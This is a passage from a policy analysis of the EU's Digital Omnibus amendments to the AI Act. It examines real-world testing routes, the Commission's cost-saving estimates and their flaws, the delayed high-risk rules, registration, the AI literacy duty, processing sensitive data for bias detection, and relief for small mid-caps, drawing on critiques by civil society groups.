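- The provider registers the test in an EU database.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with a possible extension of six more.
- Participants give informed consent, with a limited exception for law enforcement, and can withdraw at any time.
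- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The provider reports serious incidents and is liable for damage.

This route can be much quicker than a sandbox, where selection alone may take three months. But the provider gets no exit report and no protection from fines, and the authority has no duty to advise it on how to comply.

### Cars, aircraft and machinery under Article 60a

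The Omnibus introduced a separate route, Article 60a, for products in Section B of Annex I. The Commission had the car industry in mind when it proposed wider testing. Under its proposal, interested member states and the Commission would have signed voluntary written agreements setting the conditions for tests. Parliament and the Council replaced these agreements with national frameworks. A member state that wants to allow testing adopts a framework, alone or with other member states, and notifies the Commission before using it.

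A country can now act without negotiating an agreement with the Commission. But a carmaker that wants to test the same driving system in three countries may face three sets of conditions, or find that one of the countries doesn't allow such tests.

The enacted text has much stronger safeguards than the proposal, which included only the three paragraphs of Article 60 on when and with whom a provider may test, withdrawal from the test, and liability. The provider and the authority must now agree on a testing plan, and the framework must also include Article 60's rules on consent, duration, vulnerable people, qualified oversight, inspections and serious incidents. Two conditions are missing, registration in the EU database and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. Reversibility would be hard to achieve in a car, because nobody can undo an emergency stop, but the reason for leaving out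 registration is less obvious.

It is also unclear how Article 60a relates to sector law. Tests must comply with sector law, but its requirements must not prevent Article 60a from applying "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". An authority that considers a road-safety rule essential could disagree with a manufacturer about what is necessary.

Machinery makers also depend on this route, because the Omnibus moved their products to Section B. Unlike a lift manufacturer, a company that builds AI-controlled forklifts can't use Article 60, so it needs a member state that has adopted a framework. A sandbox may not help in the meantime, because the sandbox rules apply to Section B products only to the extent that the sector's own law already includes the AI Act's high-risk requirements. For machinery, that may not happen until August 2028.

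## Judging the case for simplification

The European Commission's case for the Omnibus was mainly about cost. Standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready on time, so complying with the high-risk rules would cost companies more than the legislators had expected, and smaller companies would be affected most. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission promised to reduce these costs without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

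A lack of standards plausibly raises costs. Without a standard, the provider of a recruitment tool has to work out what counts as adequate human oversight and document why its answer satisfies the law. Some manufacturers also have to pay an outside body for an assessment they could do themselves if there were a standard.

The size of the extra cost is much less certain. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, acknowledges that there are no reliable figures because most of the AI Act did not yet apply. It starts from a 2021 estimate of at most about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases.

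### What the consultations showed

The Commission cites 718 responses to three consultations in the spring of 2025, 513 responses to a call for evidence that autumn, and a panel of 106 SMEs. These figures cover the whole digital package, so they don't establish broad backing for changing the AI Act. Only one of the spring consultations was about AI, while the others dealt with cybersecurity and data.

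The answers about the AI Act support part of the Commission's case. Among companies developing AI, 62 named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools as the main obstacle, and 52 named uncertainty about which rules apply to them. In the SME panel, by contrast, more respondents reported uncertainty about the scope of the law (30%) than difficulty with standards, guidance and similar tools (18%). A delay allows time for the standards to become available, but it doesn't clarify for small firms whether their products are high-risk.

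Respondents from all groups asked for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul. NGOs, trade unions and individual citizens warned against lowering protection. Consumer associations and some standards bodies argued against slowing down, because companies might then stop investing in compliance.

### Where the savings come from

The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 to €433.2 million a year. *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (European Commission, 2025) gives a figure of up to €5 billion by 2029, but this covers the whole digital package.

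| Proposed measure | Calculation | Saving per year | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove companies' AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | A softer duty |
| Delay the high-risk rules | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | A delay with fixed dates |
| Move supervision to the AI Office | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million | The move, with more exceptions |
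| Simplify documentation for SMCs | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | The simplification |
| End registration of systems judged not high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | A shorter registration |

AI literacy, meaning staff training and knowledge about AI, accounts for half to three quarters of the total. The Commission multiplied the number of companies with at least ten employees that use AI by an assumed cost of €1,000 each. In a survey, 36% of respondents put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and some put it higher. The Commission chose a lower figure because large companies were overrepresented and many firms train their staff anyway, but it did not show how it arrived at €1,000.

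Parliament and the Council then kept a softer literacy duty, so the Commission's total applies to its proposal, not to the law. Without the savings from literacy and registration, the estimate falls to about €74 to 210 million. The true figure may be higher, because the softer duty probably still saves companies something.

The estimate for the delay comes from the same survey, which the Commission ran in September 2025 among signatories of the AI Pact, companies that had pledged to follow parts of the AI Act early. The survey received 44 responses. Asked how missing standards would affect their costs, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, about 13% expected 50 to 80%, and about 27% expected 20 to 50%. The rest gave no figure.

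Counting the first group at 80%, the next two at their midpoints and everyone else at zero gives exactly the Commission's average of 34%. This is cautious, since leaving out the companies without a figure would give about 57%. But the percentages are consistent only with a sample of 15 or 30 answers, which is very little evidence for a saving of up to €204 million. The Commission also applied the 34% to a theoretical maximum from 2021. It listed the saving as recurring every year, but the extra cost of not having standards ends once they exist, whatever the start date.

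The SMC figure seems to contain a mistake. The Commission assumed that there are 38,000 SMCs, that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules affect a tenth of the developers. This gives about 520 companies and €1 million. The published figure is 1,250 companies, which roughly matches the calculation only without the 41% step. The error hardly changes the total, but an outside check should have caught it.

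### No impact assessment

An impact assessment compares the likely effects of different policy options. The European Commission did not prepare one for the Omnibus, because it considered the amendments "technical in nature" and saw no options it could meaningfully compare. It prepared the staff working document instead.

Civil society groups rejected this reasoning. The digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International and Access Now, jointly analysed the agreed text in *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They object that the Commission made substantive changes without a robust impact assessment, relied heavily on "reality check" meetings with industry, and did not make proper use of the Advisory Forum. In May 2026, the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), one of the eight, pointed out that the forum did not yet exist.

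The negotiations also count against the Commission's reason. Parliament and the Council chose to set a fixed start date rather than a conditional one, to shorten the registration duty rather than delete it, and to soften the literacy duty rather than remove it. The Commission could have compared the same options in advance.

The Commission had little time, with less than nine months between the proposal and 2 August 2026. Urgency would have been a better reason than the one it gave, although urgency applied mainly to the delay. The Commission could have proposed the delay alone and assessed the other changes properly.

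Data protection authorities also delivered their joint opinion late, in January 2026. The Commission had published its proposal two months earlier, so they could influence Parliament and the Council but not the original draft.

### The delay

When the Commission announced the delay, experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier (Armangau, 2025, *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*). Civil society groups repeated the objection when the final text was ready. People who apply for jobs, loans or benefits will have to wait longer for protection from faulty AI systems. EDRi argues that timely guidance and well-funded authorities would have given companies more certainty than a new date.

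The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum that it did not expect the proposal to change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, but in the staff working document issued the same day, it accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for those rights. It considered the delay proportionate because applying the rules on time might be practically impossible or extremely expensive, which would restrict the freedom to conduct a business.

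The lack of standards does not by itself prove that the rules were impossible to apply, because standards are voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways, as Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, a reaction to the proposal. The AI Act does legally require an enforcement structure in each member state, so Caroli considers the governments' delays more important than the missing standards. On this view, the Omnibus gives companies extra time because governments were late in setting up enforcement.

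Because of the exemption for systems already on the market, EDRi warns that providers will hurry to launch before the new start dates.

This exemption weakens the Commission's argument about proportionality. The Commission weighed a temporary loss of protection, but if a provider launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it, the people it ranks may never get the protection of the high-risk rules. The legislators could have postponed the rules but kept 2 August 2026 as the exemption's cut-off date. Providers that launched during the delay would then have had to adapt systems they had already sold, and many businesses had told the Commission they feared retroactive requirements. However, those providers would have known about the requirements before they launched.

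### Registration and outside scrutiny

The Commission wanted providers to stop registering systems in the EU's public database if they themselves judge those systems not to be high-risk. It argued that such systems pose no significant risk.

That argument holds only if the provider has judged its own system correctly, which the register helps others to check. EDRi notes that without the register, even the authorities might not know which providers had exempted themselves, and so whose documents to request. The case for deletion looks weak given the Commission's own estimate that registration would take two and a half hours and cost €100 per company, or €148,500 a year across the EU.

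Parliament and the Council kept the registration but removed the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is available from the form. The provider still has to name the legal exception it relies on and keep a written assessment, which authorities can request. A journalist or researcher can see that a CV-screening company claims its tool does only a narrow preparatory task, but not its reasons for the claim. Since the provider has to write down those reasons anyway, leaving them off the form saves it little work.

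The European Parliament and Council of the EU also changed how equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights get a company's AI Act documents. These bodies now request them from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the company if necessary. The Commission wanted to spare companies duplicate requests, but EDRi expects the extra step to cause delays, especially in cases about police or migration systems. The rights bodies can still ask a company directly where other laws allow it, so the effect will vary between countries.

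### AI literacy

From February 2025, the AI Act required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Nobody had defined "sufficient", and businesses complained that market surveillance authorities had wide discretion to decide. In the AI Pact survey, 54% of respondents said this uncertainty had caused them extra costs, even though they had already been training their staff.

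The Commission proposed to drop the duty on companies. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage training. EDRi objected that employees need training to challenge a system's output, such as a recommendation to refuse someone welfare payments. It compared this to safety-critical work, where it said nobody would accept untrained operators.

Under the enacted text, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a specific level. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. This deals with the complaint that the standard was undefined, but it makes the duty hard to enforce, because a company that offers one short online course has arguably taken a measure.

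The Commission had stressed that a stricter duty would remain for high-risk systems, whose deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. But that duty has been postponed, so a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants will not have to meet it before December 2027, and may never have to if its system is exempt. Until then, only the softer duty covers the employees who check the scores.

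### Sensitive data for detecting bias

To find out whether a recruitment tool gives disabled applicants lower scores, a company usually needs to know which applicants are disabled. EU data protection law generally prohibits processing such information, along with data on ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed the data to detect and correct bias.

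The Commission proposed extending the exception to providers and deployers of all AI systems and models. Businesses had also asked for the threshold for processing to be lowered from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

Opponents accepted that bias is a serious problem. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm people with disabilities. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues that companies should not use bias detection to make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. EDRi adds that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data, and that systems outside the high-risk category face little oversight under the AI Act.

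Parliament and the Council extended the exception but restored the "strictly necessary" requirement. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, withhold the data from other parties, record its reasons, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination.

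This seems a reasonable compromise. A tool that helps decide who gets a public permit can discriminate even if the law does not class it as high-risk, and its provider can't correct a bias it has no way of measuring. EDRi's concern about oversight remains partly valid, but data protection law still applies. Data protection authorities can check the provider's records, and the protection will depend on whether they do.

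### Relief for small mid-caps

The Omnibus gives SMCs several advantages that the AI Act had reserved for SMEs. An SMC has fewer than 750 employees and, according to EDRi, an annual turnover of less than €150 million. It may submit simplified technical documentation on a form that the Commission still has to provide, and outside assessors must accept this form. Authorities must also take its size into account when judging its quality management.

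The largest advantage may be lower fines. For most infringements, the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For an SMC, the maximum is now the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €100 million faces a maximum fine of €3 million instead of €15 million. The Omnibus does not extend this relief to fines for prohibited practices.

EDRi objects that a company's size indicates little about the risk of its products, since a firm with a few hundred employees can sell surveillance software. The legislators replied that companies which outgrow the SME category should not suddenly face all the rules written for large corporations. They also required every provider to maintain the rigour needed for its system to comply. The requirements for the system itself are therefore the same, and the main risk is that a shorter form omits information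 an inspector needs. ECNL noted in May 2026 that the Commission had yet to explain what "simplified" would mean.

### More time, but for whom?

Many reactions concern the EU's simplification drive as a whole. *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, January 2026) describes fear of missing out on AI as a major force behind the Commission's digital policy. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) summarises Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the drive too slow and complicated. A representative of the employers' group BusinessEurope said that it was "drowning in the inertia" of working-level talks. The interviews covered the whole drive across several sectors, so they reveal little about what AI developers think of the Omnibus.

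In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the enacted Omnibus extended the deadline without changing this. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, although a standard that suits one sector may be almost meaningless in another. Few outside bodies can assess a product under several laws at once. A start-up that doesn't know how many assessments it needs may still not know by the new deadline.

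She is right that a later date does not create qualified assessors or clarify how two laws fit together. Her argument is weaker for the standards, because some may well be ready before December 2027. Besides changing dates, the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component and required the Commission to remove AI Act requirements that duplicate product law. How much this helps manufacturers will depend on the delegated acts due by August 2027.

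Raposo also argues that uncertainty favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it. The Good Lobby likewise notes that the largest companies are often best equipped to absorb compliance costs. These points weaken the Commission's claim that the changes particularly help smaller firms, and the exemption for older systems weakens it further. A start-up that launches its first recruitment tool in January 2028 must meet every high-risk requirement, while an established competitor can keep selling its unchanged 2027 tool without meeting any of them.
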